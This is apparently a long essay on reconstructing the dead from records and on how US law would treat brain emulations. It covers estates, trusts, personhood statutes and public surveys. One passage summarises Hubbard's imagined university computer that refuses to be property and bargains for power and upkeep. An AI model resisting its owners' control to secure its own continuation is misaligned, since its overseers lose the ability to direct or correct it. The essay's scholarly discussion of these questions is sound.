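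That is persuasive when the records include good brain scans, since the procedure is then much like ordinary uploading after a delay. He thinks it plausibly holds for other records too, but the case for that is weaker. A detailed scan captures much of what produced a person's memories, whereas a diary contains what she chose to write down, and many different minds could have written it. Suppose two laboratories reconstruct Ruth from the same diaries and videos, which contain nothing from 1974. One reconstruction remembers spending that year in Leeds, nursing her father, and the other remembers a love affair in Lisbon. Both teach, joke and lose their temper exactly as Ruth did on film. At most one can be close to an isomorph of her, and nobody can find out which, if either, because her brain no longer exists for comparison.

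Both women would still matter morally if they were conscious, since how a mind came to exist does not in itself affect its status. Their makers might also have wronged other people. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI that could work out someone's inner thoughts from her public behaviour could violate her privacy "merely by thinking". An accurate reconstruction of Ruth would require inferring things she had told nobody. It would also expose her sister, who is still alive and appears on almost every page of the diaries.

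### When the memories are invented

Dearnaley would accept much less than an isomorph. In *3. Uploading*, he counts a model as an upload if it simulates a person's behaviour accurately enough, even if its makers built it from statistical data about her without emulating any synapses. It might be an ordinary language model, trained first on humans in general and then on one individual. He writes that the technical details "don't really matter much". He cares that such a model would have human goals, so it would inherit the original's vote and rights like any other upload.

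Suppose a company builds a model of Ruth this way, and her sister can't tell its emails from Ruth's. Asked about 1974, the model describes an affair in Lisbon, although the real Ruth spent that year in Leeds. The answer is false but not a lie, because the model's training rewarded plausible answers and such an affair would have been in character for Ruth. Since no record contradicts the story, the model passes every behavioural test the company can set.

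The false memory is no reason to deny the model moral status. Human memory is unreliable too, and a woman who woke from a brain injury believing in an affair that never happened would keep all her rights. The main reason for doubt is that the company trained the model to behave like Ruth, so its behaviour is poor evidence that it feels anything. The best arguments that emulations could be conscious depend on reproducing the brain's internal workings. Dearnaley allows that a model might even match some correlates of neural firing, which would strengthen the case, but Ruth's diaries and videos contain no such data.

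The memory of the affair matters much more if the question is whether the model is Ruth. Psychological theories of identity require her memories to come from her life. The model's memory of her wedding arguably does, through the diary, but its memory of the affair comes from stories about other people. One such error would be harmless, but if the model has invented most of her private life, it is more like a new individual with Ruth's manner and a partly fictional past.

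The model therefore should not be given everything that Ruth had. If it is conscious, it should be protected against torture and deletion on its own account. But it should not get her house, and nobody should rely on its word that her nephew borrowed $5,000 in 1998. Giving it her vote would be a problem even if every memory were accurate. Dearnaley's limit of one vote per biological original discourages copying. But if good enough records could restore a dead person's vote, whoever held the largest archive could add a great many voters without copying anyone, since very roughly 110 billion people have died and only about 8 billion are alive.

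Dearnaley could reply that a model which invents memories is not accurate enough to be an upload. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but applying it depends heavily on technical details. When the records don't cover a memory, only knowledge of how the company built the model could show whether the memory came from Ruth's life.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

A present-day chatbot of Ruth would be a language model given her letters and told to answer as she would. No standard theory of identity implies that it is Ruth. It is slightly less clear whether the chatbot is conscious at all, because Bostrom and Shulman think the answer is not obvious for current AIs. But even if the underlying model had interests, there is little reason to expect them to be Ruth's.

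Bostrom and Shulman think a well-off digital mind could permissibly play a character who is in pain or bereaved, as human actors do, unless the performance is so thorough that it creates an inner model of the character which itself suffers. On this account, a chatbot that imitates Ruth during her last illness is probably no worse than an actor playing her. But a far more detailed imitation might contain someone who really is ill and frightened, even if its makers wanted only a convincing performance.

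For now, the people most clearly at risk are the living. If Ruth's widower talks to the chatbot every night, the company could double the price, have "Ruth" recommend a funeral plan, or shut the service down. He might also come to believe in the affair in Lisbon. That would hurt him, and many people would say it also wronged Ruth.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is absent, and once it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, a false story about Ruth cannot harm her either. She will never hear it, and she no longer has a life that it could make worse.

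The first part of this argument is easier to resist than the second. A man whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off even if he never finds out, so perhaps people can be harmed by things they never experience. But the man exists, so his case doesn't show how someone who no longer exists could be harmed. In the 1980s the philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher replied that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as she was when alive. On their view, the chatbot's story harms the living Ruth because it defeats her interest in being remembered truthfully.

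Defenders of the view that the chatbot harms her say that it makes something true of the past without changing the past. If a woman becomes president in 2040, it becomes true that her grandmother, who died in 2010, was the grandmother of a future president, even though nothing happened to the grandmother in 2040. Sceptics accept this but doubt that a truth of this kind could be bad for anyone.

The view also risks counting too many interests. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting her to recover. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, his own life has not gone any better. Defenders therefore need to count only interests closely connected with a person's own life. That would include Ruth's wish that nobody put words in her mouth, but not her hope that a local football team would win the league.

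Someone who agrees with Epicurus can still support wills and respect for graves, because they reassure the living that others will carry out their wishes too. This explains most of the practice, but it less easily explains why we should keep a promise that only one person heard. If Ruth's sister promised the dying Ruth that she would burn a notebook unread, then read it and told nobody, no one else would feel less secure, yet she still seems to have let Ruth down. So it is reasonable to give the wishes of the dead some weight, though less than the urgent interests of anyone who can still suffer.

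Suppose Ruth had written that nobody should ever reconstruct her, and someone did it anyway. If anything can wrong the dead, this wronged Ruth. But if the reconstruction is conscious, deleting her to honour the instruction would kill someone who had no part in breaking it. It would be better to punish whoever made the reconstruction and let her choose another name.

### A share for past generations

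If the dead can be harmed, they can presumably be benefited too. Bostrom and Shulman think there is at least a "colorable claim", or one worth taking seriously, that the dead can be benefited. They mention carrying out dead people's wishes, promoting their values and constructing "more or less accurate replicas" of them. They infer that if AI makes humanity enormously rich, past generations should perhaps count as equal beneficiaries. They find it very plausible that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation.

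Equal shares would give the dead about 93% of the total, since there are about 110 billion dead and 8 billion living. If the dead got 1% instead, each living person would have about 1,400 times as much as each dead person. The smaller share is much easier to defend under uncertainty, because the living would lose very little if it turned out that nobody can benefit the dead.

Trustees would have difficulty deciding how to spend the money. Many people in the past wanted their descendants to have enough to eat, which a rich society would probably ensure anyway. Others wanted to burn heretics or keep slaves. Trustees who funded only the acceptable wishes would be promoting only the past values that people in the present approve of.

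The problem with replicas is that they may do little for the dead. If a reconstruction of Ruth is Ruth, she benefits enormously. If it is a new person, nearly all of the benefit goes to that person, and Ruth gets at most the fulfilment of a wish, if she had one. The money would then mostly pay for additional future people, chosen because they resemble the dead. Replicas would also favour people who left good records. A peasant who died in 1300 left nothing to reconstruct her from, so she would get nothing if the whole share went on replicas.

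Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived, or even everyone who left records. He considers leaving money in a bank account to pay them for it, but is unsure whether today's financial system will matter by then. He instead writes about uploading, in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong". A fund for past generations could pay to reconstruct people whether or not our successors found them interesting.

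### Whom the law protects

Courts have so far dealt with much simpler imitations. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, in a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, after nine relatives and friends had spoken, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, had the idea after struggling to work out what he would have said, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

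The likeness first said that it was an AI recreation, as OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports. It then told Horcasitas that "in another life, we probably could have been friends", and spoke of forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and referred to Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years in prison, although KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) says that prosecutors had asked for nine.

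On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. According to Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the court reasoned that the family could show genuine footage of Pelkey, but that the synthetic part was unreliable because it presented what his sister had imagined as if it came directly from him. Disclosing that it was AI did not solve this problem. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court, so the ruling may not stand.

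Wales told KJZZ that the family's job that day was to humanise her brother, and that if people found the video too emotional, "That was the point." She is right that victims' families are allowed to move a judge, but if she had read the same words as her own belief about what Chris would have said, Lang would have known the belief was hers. Her family's lawyer and the prosecutors argued that the video accurately represented Pelkey's character. That doesn't answer the objection, because an accurate portrayal of his character doesn't show that he felt the forgiveness it expressed, just as an accurate likeness of Ruth's character wouldn't show that she went to Lisbon. Even a conscious reconstruction of a victim could sincerely report a forgiveness that the victim never felt.

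Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, complained in ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing* that Pelkey's family was "putting words in his mouth", which sounds like a wrong to Pelkey. The appeal court's ruling, however, protects Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing, and only incidentally protects Pelkey's interest in the truth about whether he really forgave his killer.

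Statutes on digital replicas mainly protect people other than the dead and their simulations. California's Civil Code treats a dead person's likeness as property if it has commercial value, and lets her heirs or whoever buys the rights control it for 70 years after her death. A 2024 amendment lets them sue over a realistic digital replica used in a film or recording without consent, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. A 2020 New York statute gave dead performers 40 years of protection. As first passed, it let a producer avoid liability by adding a conspicuous disclaimer, so it was partly meant to keep audiences from being misled. China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue when someone misuses her name or likeness or damages her reputation.

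None of these rules protects the simulation itself. A likeness in a film, or in a video like Pelkey's, doesn't need protection for its own sake because it isn't conscious. But the rules could do great harm if a court applied them to a conscious reconstruction of Ruth. Heirs who can make a studio withdraw an unauthorised replica might argue that they can have her withdrawn too, and heirs who had agreed to her creation could sell the rights to her face and voice without asking her.

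## How would existing law treat an emulation?

No court has had to decide what an emulation is in law, so the best available answer comes from applying ordinary rules that were written without emulations in mind. Suppose Marta, a 66-year-old engineer in Phoenix, Arizona, has terminal cancer. She has a house and savings worth $900,000 in total, no husband or children, and a brother called Leo. Her will leaves everything to "my emulation". On Tuesday a private laboratory preserves, slices and scans her brain, which kills her. On Wednesday it starts her emulation, who remembers signing the consent forms and wants to go home.

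### Death and the estate

Arizona, like most US states, treats someone as dead once her circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once all functions of her entire brain have. Marta meets both tests on Tuesday. Neither test concerns memory or personality, so it doesn't matter that hers may be running on a computer by Wednesday. The emulation's lawyer could argue that Marta's brain functions did not stop irreversibly, since they resumed the next day. But the computer does what her brain used to do without restoring the brain itself, just as a dialysis machine filters blood without restoring the kidneys.

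The laboratory has a more urgent problem, because if Marta was alive when the technicians began, they killed her. In American criminal law, a victim's consent is generally no defence to homicide. In *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* (1992), a man with a brain tumour wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain. A California appeal court held that he had no constitutional right to other people's help in dying, so his helpers would have risked prosecution. A cautious laboratory would wait for a doctor to declare Marta dead, even though the delay might damage her brain.

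Under Arizona's probate code, Marta's executor pays her debts and gives what is left to the beneficiaries of her will. The emulation can't inherit anything, because a will can only leave property to a person. Even if a judge overlooked this, Arizona normally requires a beneficiary to outlive the deceased by 120 hours, and the emulation did not exist when Marta died. A child conceived before the death and born after it can inherit, but nobody has written a similar exception for emulations. The gift therefore fails, and Leo inherits the house as Marta's closest relative.

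According to *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013), there would be no inheritance proceedings if the law regarded the emulation as the same person as the original. Marta would still own her house on Wednesday morning, and she would still owe whatever she had borrowed.

Correcting a record of death is hard even for a living human. In 2013 an Ohio probate judge told Donald Miller in person that he was still legally dead, because the three-year limit for challenging his 1994 declaration of death had passed. Miller was clearly the man in the record, and the record was wrong. Marta's death certificate would be accurate under Arizona's definition, so her emulation would have to persuade a court that someone who is legally dead can still own a house.

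### Who owns the scan?

Marta could give her body to the laboratory under Arizona's anatomical gift law, and the slices of her brain would then belong to it. The laboratory would have difficulty claiming copyright in the scan, because American copyright protects only original work. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeal court held that digital models of Toyota's vehicles were not original because they copied the vehicles' shapes so faithfully. The same reasoning should apply to a brain scan, and the more accurate the scan, the weaker the claim to copyright. The laboratory would instead have to rely on trade secrecy, its contract with Marta and its possession of the only file.

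The program that runs the scan is ordinary software, written by engineers, so its developer owns the copyright. The hardware may belong to a cloud company. Marta's emulation could therefore depend on three businesses, any of which could stop her by withdrawing a licence or ending a lease.

Marta's contract with the laboratory might oblige it to keep the emulation running, and her executor could probably enforce it. But an executor works for the estate, which in practice means Leo. If Marta paid $300,000 in advance for thirty years of computing, Leo might prefer a refund. Executors also close the estate, usually within a year or two, and after that it would be unclear who could enforce the contract.

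Ownership also determines whom the criminal law protects. A hacker who copied the emulation would probably commit a federal computer crime, but the victim would be the laboratory. If the laboratory kept her in constant pain, it would probably break no Arizona law, because assault requires a human victim and cruelty statutes cover animals. If it deleted her, in law it would be disposing of its own file. Any wages she earned would go to the laboratory. Statutes on digital replicas would at most give someone like Leo a say over how others used Marta's face and voice.

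### Natural persons, companies and the right to sue

Lawyers call human beings natural persons, to distinguish them from artificial legal persons such as companies. Ships and municipalities are legal persons too, as Liebman notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Under what he calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has rights or duties, so lawmakers could make almost anything a legal person. Under the bundle theory, which he associates with the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, personhood is a set of particular rights and burdens, such as owning property and being liable for harm, and an entity can have some of them without the rest.

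US law fits the bundle theory quite well, because it gives companies some human rights and withholds others.

| Under US law | Adult citizen | Company | Emulation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can own property and make contracts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can sue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a constitutional right to political speech | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can refuse to incriminate itself | Yes | No | No |
| Can marry and vote | Yes | No | No |
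| Can have an owner | No | Yes, through its shares | Yes, as data and hardware |

If an Arizona statute made emulations legal persons in the way companies are, Marta's emulation could keep her wages, but someone could still buy or dissolve her as they could a company. To prevent this, she would also need the protections that humans have.

She could not currently sue for either because, as Liebman notes, only a person can have standing, the right to bring a claim. Someone else might sue on her behalf, as campaigners have done for animals, but American courts have consistently refused to recognise animals as persons. They have cited the long exclusion of animals from the category, dictionary definitions, the intentions of constitutional framers, and the idea that only humans and their legal creations can be persons.

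Most of these reasons would count against an emulation too, since no eighteenth-century drafter had one in mind. But in 2014 a New York court also rejected a claim for a chimpanzee on the ground that he could not bear legal duties. That objection would not apply to Marta's emulation, who could pay taxes, keep a contract and understand why a judge had fined her. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), the federal appeal court whose rulings bind Arizona's federal courts accepted that Congress could authorise lawsuits in the name of an animal, but dismissed a claim brought for whales and dolphins because Congress had not done so. If Congress authorised it, an emulation might therefore be able to sue in federal court before anyone had decided whether she was a person in any wider sense.

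### Controlling money without owning it

Marta knew all this before the scan, so she could have tried to set aside her money for the emulation, most obviously in a trust. A trustee holds the property and must manage it for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee steals or mismanages it.

Estate lawyers already write trusts for people who plan to be cryonically preserved. A dead person cannot be a beneficiary, so a typical trust names relatives or a charity as interim beneficiaries and requires the trustee to give the money to the trust's creator if he or she is revived. Such a trust may have to last for centuries, which is possible in states such as South Dakota that no longer limit how long a private trust can last.

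A trust that pays out when Marta is "revived" could easily leave her emulation with nothing. A patient whose body had thawed and recovered would be a living human, identifiable by fingerprints, but the emulation has no body. The charity that keeps the money if nobody is revived would have a financial incentive to argue that Marta had not been, and the emulation could not appear in court to dispute this. A careful lawyer would define revival to include emulation, but the trustee still could not transfer the money to someone who cannot legally own it.

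He could spend it on her, though, much as trustees spend money on pets. In a campaign email, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, describes pets as legal persons for the limited purpose of Utah's pet-trust statute, which ensures that money set aside for their care is spent on it. An emulation is not an animal, so Marta would need a more general kind of purpose trust. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which Arizona and most other states have adopted in some form, a human enforcer can take the trustee to court, but the trust generally lasts no more than 21 years, and a judge can reduce the fund if it holds more than its purpose requires. Delaware allows purpose trusts without a time limit, so Marta would do better there. Even then, the emulation would depend on the enforcer noticing and caring what happened to her.

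A company would give an emulation more control over daily decisions. It could hold everything the emulation depends on by owning the scan, licensing the software and buying the servers, and its managers could do whatever the emulation suggested. But a Delaware corporation must have human directors, and shareholders can replace them or sell the business with the emulation inside it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company could avoid these constraints. Its human founder would bind the company to follow a program's decisions and then leave it without members. In many states, a company without members must dissolve after about 90 days. Bayern has proposed ways around that rule, but they seem not to have been tested in court.

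A foundation has no shareholders. In Liechtenstein, for instance, a founder can set one up with a private purpose and a council to carry it out, and the foundation then owns its assets as a legal person. Marta could have created one to keep her emulation running and to follow her reasonable instructions. This would remove the risk of a sale but not the risk of a bad council. If the members decided that storing her on a disk was a cheaper way to carry out the purpose, she would need a human with legal rights against the foundation to stop them.

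The simplest arrangement is for Leo to keep the money in his own bank account and do what the emulation asks. It would cost nothing to set up and could work well for years. But his creditors could seize the money, his wife might claim part of it in a divorce, and his children would inherit it when he died. He could also change his mind, and the emulation could not hold him to his promise because she cannot make a contract.

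Marta's best plan would probably combine several of these. A purpose trust in Delaware could own a company that owned the scan and the servers, with a paid enforcer who had permission to inspect them and to speak to the emulation in private. She would have to finish the paperwork before the scan was made, because afterwards the money would be Leo's and the emulation couldn't sign anything. The plan would also work only if the laboratory agreed to sell the scan. If the laboratory kept a second copy, that copy would have none of these protections.

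### Hubbard's test

Legal scholars have also proposed ways for an artificial being to become a person. Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) opens with an imagined university computer system that refuses to be property and offers its users 70% of its computing capacity in return for power and upkeep. Hubbard argues that a manufactured being should have a legal right to own itself if its behaviour shows three capacities.

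- It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication. It must be able to learn, but it does not necessarily need a body.
- It has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out a plan for its life. It must care about surviving and also about something beyond survival. Hubbard borrows an example from the philosopher John Rawls of a man who loves counting blades of grass, and thinks a machine with the same passion would qualify.
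- It can live in a community with other persons, at least on the basis of mutual self-interest.

Hubbard sets the standard at the level of an ordinary adult. Marta's emulation would easily meet it, because she would think, plan and get on with people about as well as Marta did. Hubbard mentions a copied human who lives only as data, but calls the idea largely speculative and sets it aside.

Passing the test creates only a presumption of personhood, which Hubbard would let lawmakers override for a very good independent reason. He takes seriously the possibility that a being with superior abilities could replace humans as the dominant species. A single emulation with Marta's talents poses no such threat, though a million fast copies of her might. That risk seems a better reason to restrict copying than to let a laboratory own the one emulation that exists. Hubbard limits his argument to self-ownership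 and leaves voting and other political rights for separate treatment.

Hubbard's test looks only at behaviour, because he wants courts to avoid arguments about the nature of consciousness. This was more attractive in 2011 than it is now, when a judge who relied on words alone might grant self-ownership to a chatbot built from Marta's emails. Hubbard does require the machine to care about its plan, and he says the machines of his own day only appeared to have emotions. But to tell whether a machine cares or only appears to, a court would probably need evidence about how it works. An emulation could supply that evidence by pointing to the brain it came from.

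### Muzyka's three kinds of legal status

Muzyka starts from emulations in particular. He describes three ways in which the law might classify one.

The law could treat an emulation as property, in which case its owner could pause, rewind or erase it. Muzyka describes a gentler version in which the law protects an emulation from desecration, as it does human remains. He imagines a family that keeps the emulation in something like an urn and turns it on for birthdays and anniversaries, which he thinks could drive it insane. Respect for remains mostly serves the feelings of the living, so it is a poor model for a mind that is awake. Treating an emulation as remains would also give Leo the most say.

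The law could instead give an emulation some human rights without personhood. Owners could not make harmful changes to it and could delete it only under statutory rules, but they could still put it to work in dangerous places. Muzyka compares this status with that of livestock and with the Roman description of a slave as a talking tool. He considers this approach fairly plausible because lawyers usually expect a human to have a body and human parents.

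Finally, the law could treat the emulation as a human person. Someone with an artificial arm is still human, and Muzyka thinks the same should be true of someone with an artificial brain. The argument is good when surgeons replace a patient's brain piece by piece while the rest of her body stays alive. It is weaker in Marta's case, because she leaves no living body for the artificial brain to be part of.

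Muzyka also considers a scan that leaves the original alive. If the emulation gained its rights only when the original died, it would have a motive to kill the original. His alternatives are to keep the emulation switched off until the original dies, to have the original supervise it for three to five years as if it were a teenager, or to treat it at once as a separate adult. Under the last plan, it would have its own first name and the legal status of a grown-up descendant, with no share in the original's copyrights or seats on company boards. This plan is probably the easiest to fit into existing law, and it would suit Marta's emulation too. Leo could keep the house, since Arizona doesn't require parents to leave anything to their adult children, and the emulation would be free to earn her own living.

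### Statutes that deny personhood to AI

By contrast, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood or consciousness. Arizona's is not among them. The table shows each state's position in late 2026 or at its last recorded action.

| State | Status | What it excludes |
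|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI and inanimate objects, among others |
| Utah | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court | AI and inanimate objects, among others |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" |
| Ohio | In a House committee | Any system that simulates humanlike cognitive functions by computation |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, apparently stalled | AI |

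None of these laws or bills is aimed at emulations. Liebman reports that the Idaho sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Whether these measures would cover Marta's emulation depends on their definitions.

The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that AI and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", but defines neither term. It appears among Idaho's rules on who can be a party to a civil action, so it bears directly on the right to sue. The emulation's lawyer could argue that the emulation's intelligence is Marta's own and that only the hardware is artificial. A judge could reply that an intelligence that runs as software is AI in the ordinary sense of the term, whoever it was modelled on. Even if the judge agreed with the lawyer, the state could still argue that a server is an inanimate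 object.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other governmental bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing. One is AI, which is again left undefined. The last is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being, meaning a member of Homo sapiens. Taxonomic domains classify living organisms, so this entry probably does not cover an emulation, which belongs to no species. The entries for AI and inanimate objects probably still would. The sponsor described the bill as defining personhood as a human being, "and that's it", which would not encourage a judge to interpret it in an emulation's favour.

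The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) is challenging the Utah law. It argues that anything with even one legal right is a legal person, so the law stops courts from recognising any rights for anything outside Homo sapiens, and that this violates the separation of powers. This overstates how much the law covers, since companies are not on the list and keep their rights. The argument about the courts is stronger, because a Utah judge faced with a convincing emulation could do nothing unless a later legislature repealed the ban. The state asked the trial court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in June 2026 according to The Regulatory Review.

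Tennessee's law is the hardest for an emulation to avoid. As proposed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) excludes software programs and machines from the word "person" throughout the state's code, so whether an emulation counted as AI would not matter. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists it as enacted in April 2026. But the law only supplies a default definition, and unlike Utah's, it does not forbid granting an emulation rights under another name. The Regulatory Review also counts North Dakota, but according to Liebman, the state's legislature removed the ban on AI personhood before passing its bill and left only a general definition of "person".

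The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest. It covers any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produces outputs by computational methods, which describes an emulation almost exactly. The bill would declare an emulation nonsentient and bar her from marrying, managing a company or owning anything, including a bank account. Everything she earned would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated her. The management ban would make it riskier to give her formal control of a company, though her human nominees could still take her advice.

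The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, is mainly worried about people who blame machines for their own wrongdoing. He told News From The States that courts should be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". That aim is sensible for a product with an owner, but an emulation might itself be the wrongdoer, and the bill would hold someone else liable. Claggett also chairs the committee that has the bill. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, he said in November 2026 that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, with a deadline in mid-December.

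Other bills have had similar trouble. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on Oklahoma's bill after 21 April. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that a Missouri senator blamed White House pressure for stalling his ban. His colleagues feared the state could lose almost $90 million in federal money.

The Regulatory Review criticises all these measures for having no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them as the science changes. It suggests that they expire unless legislators renew them every ten years. The criticism matters more for emulations than for chatbots, since the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected the first human emulation around 2125, about a century after Idaho enacted its law.

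### Slavery and the Constitution

State law gives way to the federal Constitution, so a constitutional right could protect Marta's emulation even in Utah. The Thirteenth Amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. It looks promising because it does not use the word "person" to describe who is protected, and it binds private owners as well as governments. If it applied, the laboratory could not force the emulation to work, whatever Marta had signed.

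Campaigners tried this argument for five orcas at SeaWorld. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, holding that only humans can suffer slavery or involuntary servitude. Marta's emulation would have a better argument than the orcas, because she could refuse an order, explain why and ask for wages. She would still have to persuade a court that she is human in the relevant sense, or that the ban covers anyone who can be enslaved in the way humans were. The judge in the orca case relied heavily on what the amendment's drafters meant in 1865, and most current Supreme Court justices favour that kind of reasoning.

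International texts sometimes use broader language. Hubbard quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which "no one" may be held in slavery and "everyone" has the right to recognition as a person before the law. But the Declaration's first article describes human beings as "born free", and the Declaration is not binding in American courts.

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process. A forum post called *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding "Personhood" for Nonhuman Intelligences* quotes *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court found that the Constitution uses "person" almost entirely for people already born. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022 without deciding whether a fetus is a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that laws in Idaho and Utah treat embryos as people but deny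 personhood to AI. Supporters of embryo personhood often argue from what an embryo could become. A stored scan that has never been run also has the potential to think and speak, and a running emulation already does both.

Courts have applied "person" in this amendment to companies since the 1880s, so the word can't require birth. But a company's rights ultimately serve the humans behind it. Marta's emulation would claim rights for herself, and the only human with a legal interest in her might be trying to delete her.

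Her lawyer could try to avoid the problem by arguing that she is Marta. In that case she was born in the United States, she is a citizen, and no state can deny her personhood by calling her software. But the argument depends on a psychological theory of identity that many philosophers reject. Accepting it would also mean that the death certificate is wrong and that Leo has been living in Marta's house, which he may have to give back, so a judge who wanted to protect the emulation would find it much easier to treat her as a new person.

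## Which legal and property rights would emulations probably be granted?

An emulation would own nothing under present law, but lawmakers will probably have decades to change the law before the first one exists. A rich democracy would probably protect emulations from cruelty first, then let them own property, make contracts and go to court, and finally let them vote, with restrictions.

This forecast relies on indirect evidence because very few surveys have covered emulations. The evidence consists of opinions about AI, who would gain or lose from each right, and how earlier lawmakers treated companies and married women.

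### What people say about digital minds

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports three nationally representative surveys of American adults, with 3,500 respondents in all. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, almost the same as in 2021. About 76% agreed that torturing a sentient AI is wrong, and 69% wanted to ban sentient AI.

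The definition of "robots/AIs" behind these figures mentioned virtual copies of human brains, but most respondents were probably picturing robots and chatbots. One question asked about emulations specifically. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI. "Exact digital copies of human brains" scored highest at 3.43, compared with 3.34 for human-like companion robots and 2.46 for video game characters. The lead of 0.09 over companion robots is small given that an emulation might have a real person's memories, though the survey did not explain what such a copy would be like. Concern is also different from support for rights, since many people feel concern for laboratory mice but think a university may own them.

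Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 American internet users about eleven possible rights for future AI and robots, but not about emulations. They opposed ten, including rights to own assets, to sue and to be paid. They favoured only protection from cruelty, and support for that fell when the question called it a "right". People seem more willing to forbid cruelty than to give a machine a claim against anyone, and most animal welfare laws take roughly the same approach.

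Each participant then read one of four short briefings and answered again. A briefing on companies and other non-human legal persons, such as New Zealand's Whanganui River, raised average support by 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2. One on women, slaves and children, whose rights the law has limited, raised it by only 0.13. Neither made the ten unpopular rights popular. For robots, a comparison with companies seems more persuasive than a comparison with slaves. The reverse might be true for Marta's emulation, because she could say that she had all these rights until recently.

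Experts also expect the public to be more willing to forbid harm than to grant civil rights. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025. They asked what share of citizens would support certain protections ten years after the first digital mind (a computer system with subjective experience) was created. The median forecast was 50% for basic protection from harm and 30% for civil rights such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of those who answered expected a majority to support civil rights.

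Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, so these are forecasts about AI. Emulations would probably have a better chance of being granted rights, because the same experts thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, and because emulations would have relatives to vouch for them. The sample probably also included too many people who take digital minds seriously, although it is hard to say whether that made them more optimistic about how everyone else would respond.

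In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies in which 952 participants read about a scientist who transfers his mind to another medium and judged whether he had acted wrongly. Those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared a lot about purity condemned him more, while science fiction fans and people who feared death were more approving. The studies measured attitudes to the act of uploading, not views on what anyone would owe the scientist afterwards. They suggest that some opposition to emulations would have little to do with jobs or money, and that economic arguments would not remove it.

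### Campaigning for your future self

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley points out that emulations are unusual because some living people would expect to become one. Few of these people would choose to be uploaded into slavery unless it was their only way to avoid death, and they would campaign for upload rights while still alive. He concludes that society must either prevent uploading, in law or in effect, or give uploads something close to human rights.

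People who want to be emulated might help win rights for emulations, because they would already have votes and probably money, as the first emulations are likely to be expensive. They would have much the same reason to support these rights as a 40-year-old has to support pensions, whereas slave owners never expected to become slaves. But the group might be small. Only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up for cryonic preservation, and they have not changed inheritance law.

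They would also campaign mainly for the rights they expected to need. Someone planning to be emulated with $5 million in the bank would want her emulation to be able to keep the money and sue the company that hosts it. Her children, who stand to inherit the $5 million, might campaign against those rights. She might care much less about Nadia, whose employer resets her every night, and might plan to employ a few emulations like Nadia.

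A commenter objected that slaves or other mostly powerless people have often been a significant majority, so a society can exclude most of its members for a long time, and that even now no country lets every human vote. Dearnaley replied that societies have become more equal over the last few centuries because technology makes an oppressed class more dangerous. A few angry people with technical skills can sabotage a complex economy, and some might obtain weapons of mass destruction. The commenter answered that the operators of emulations could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often.

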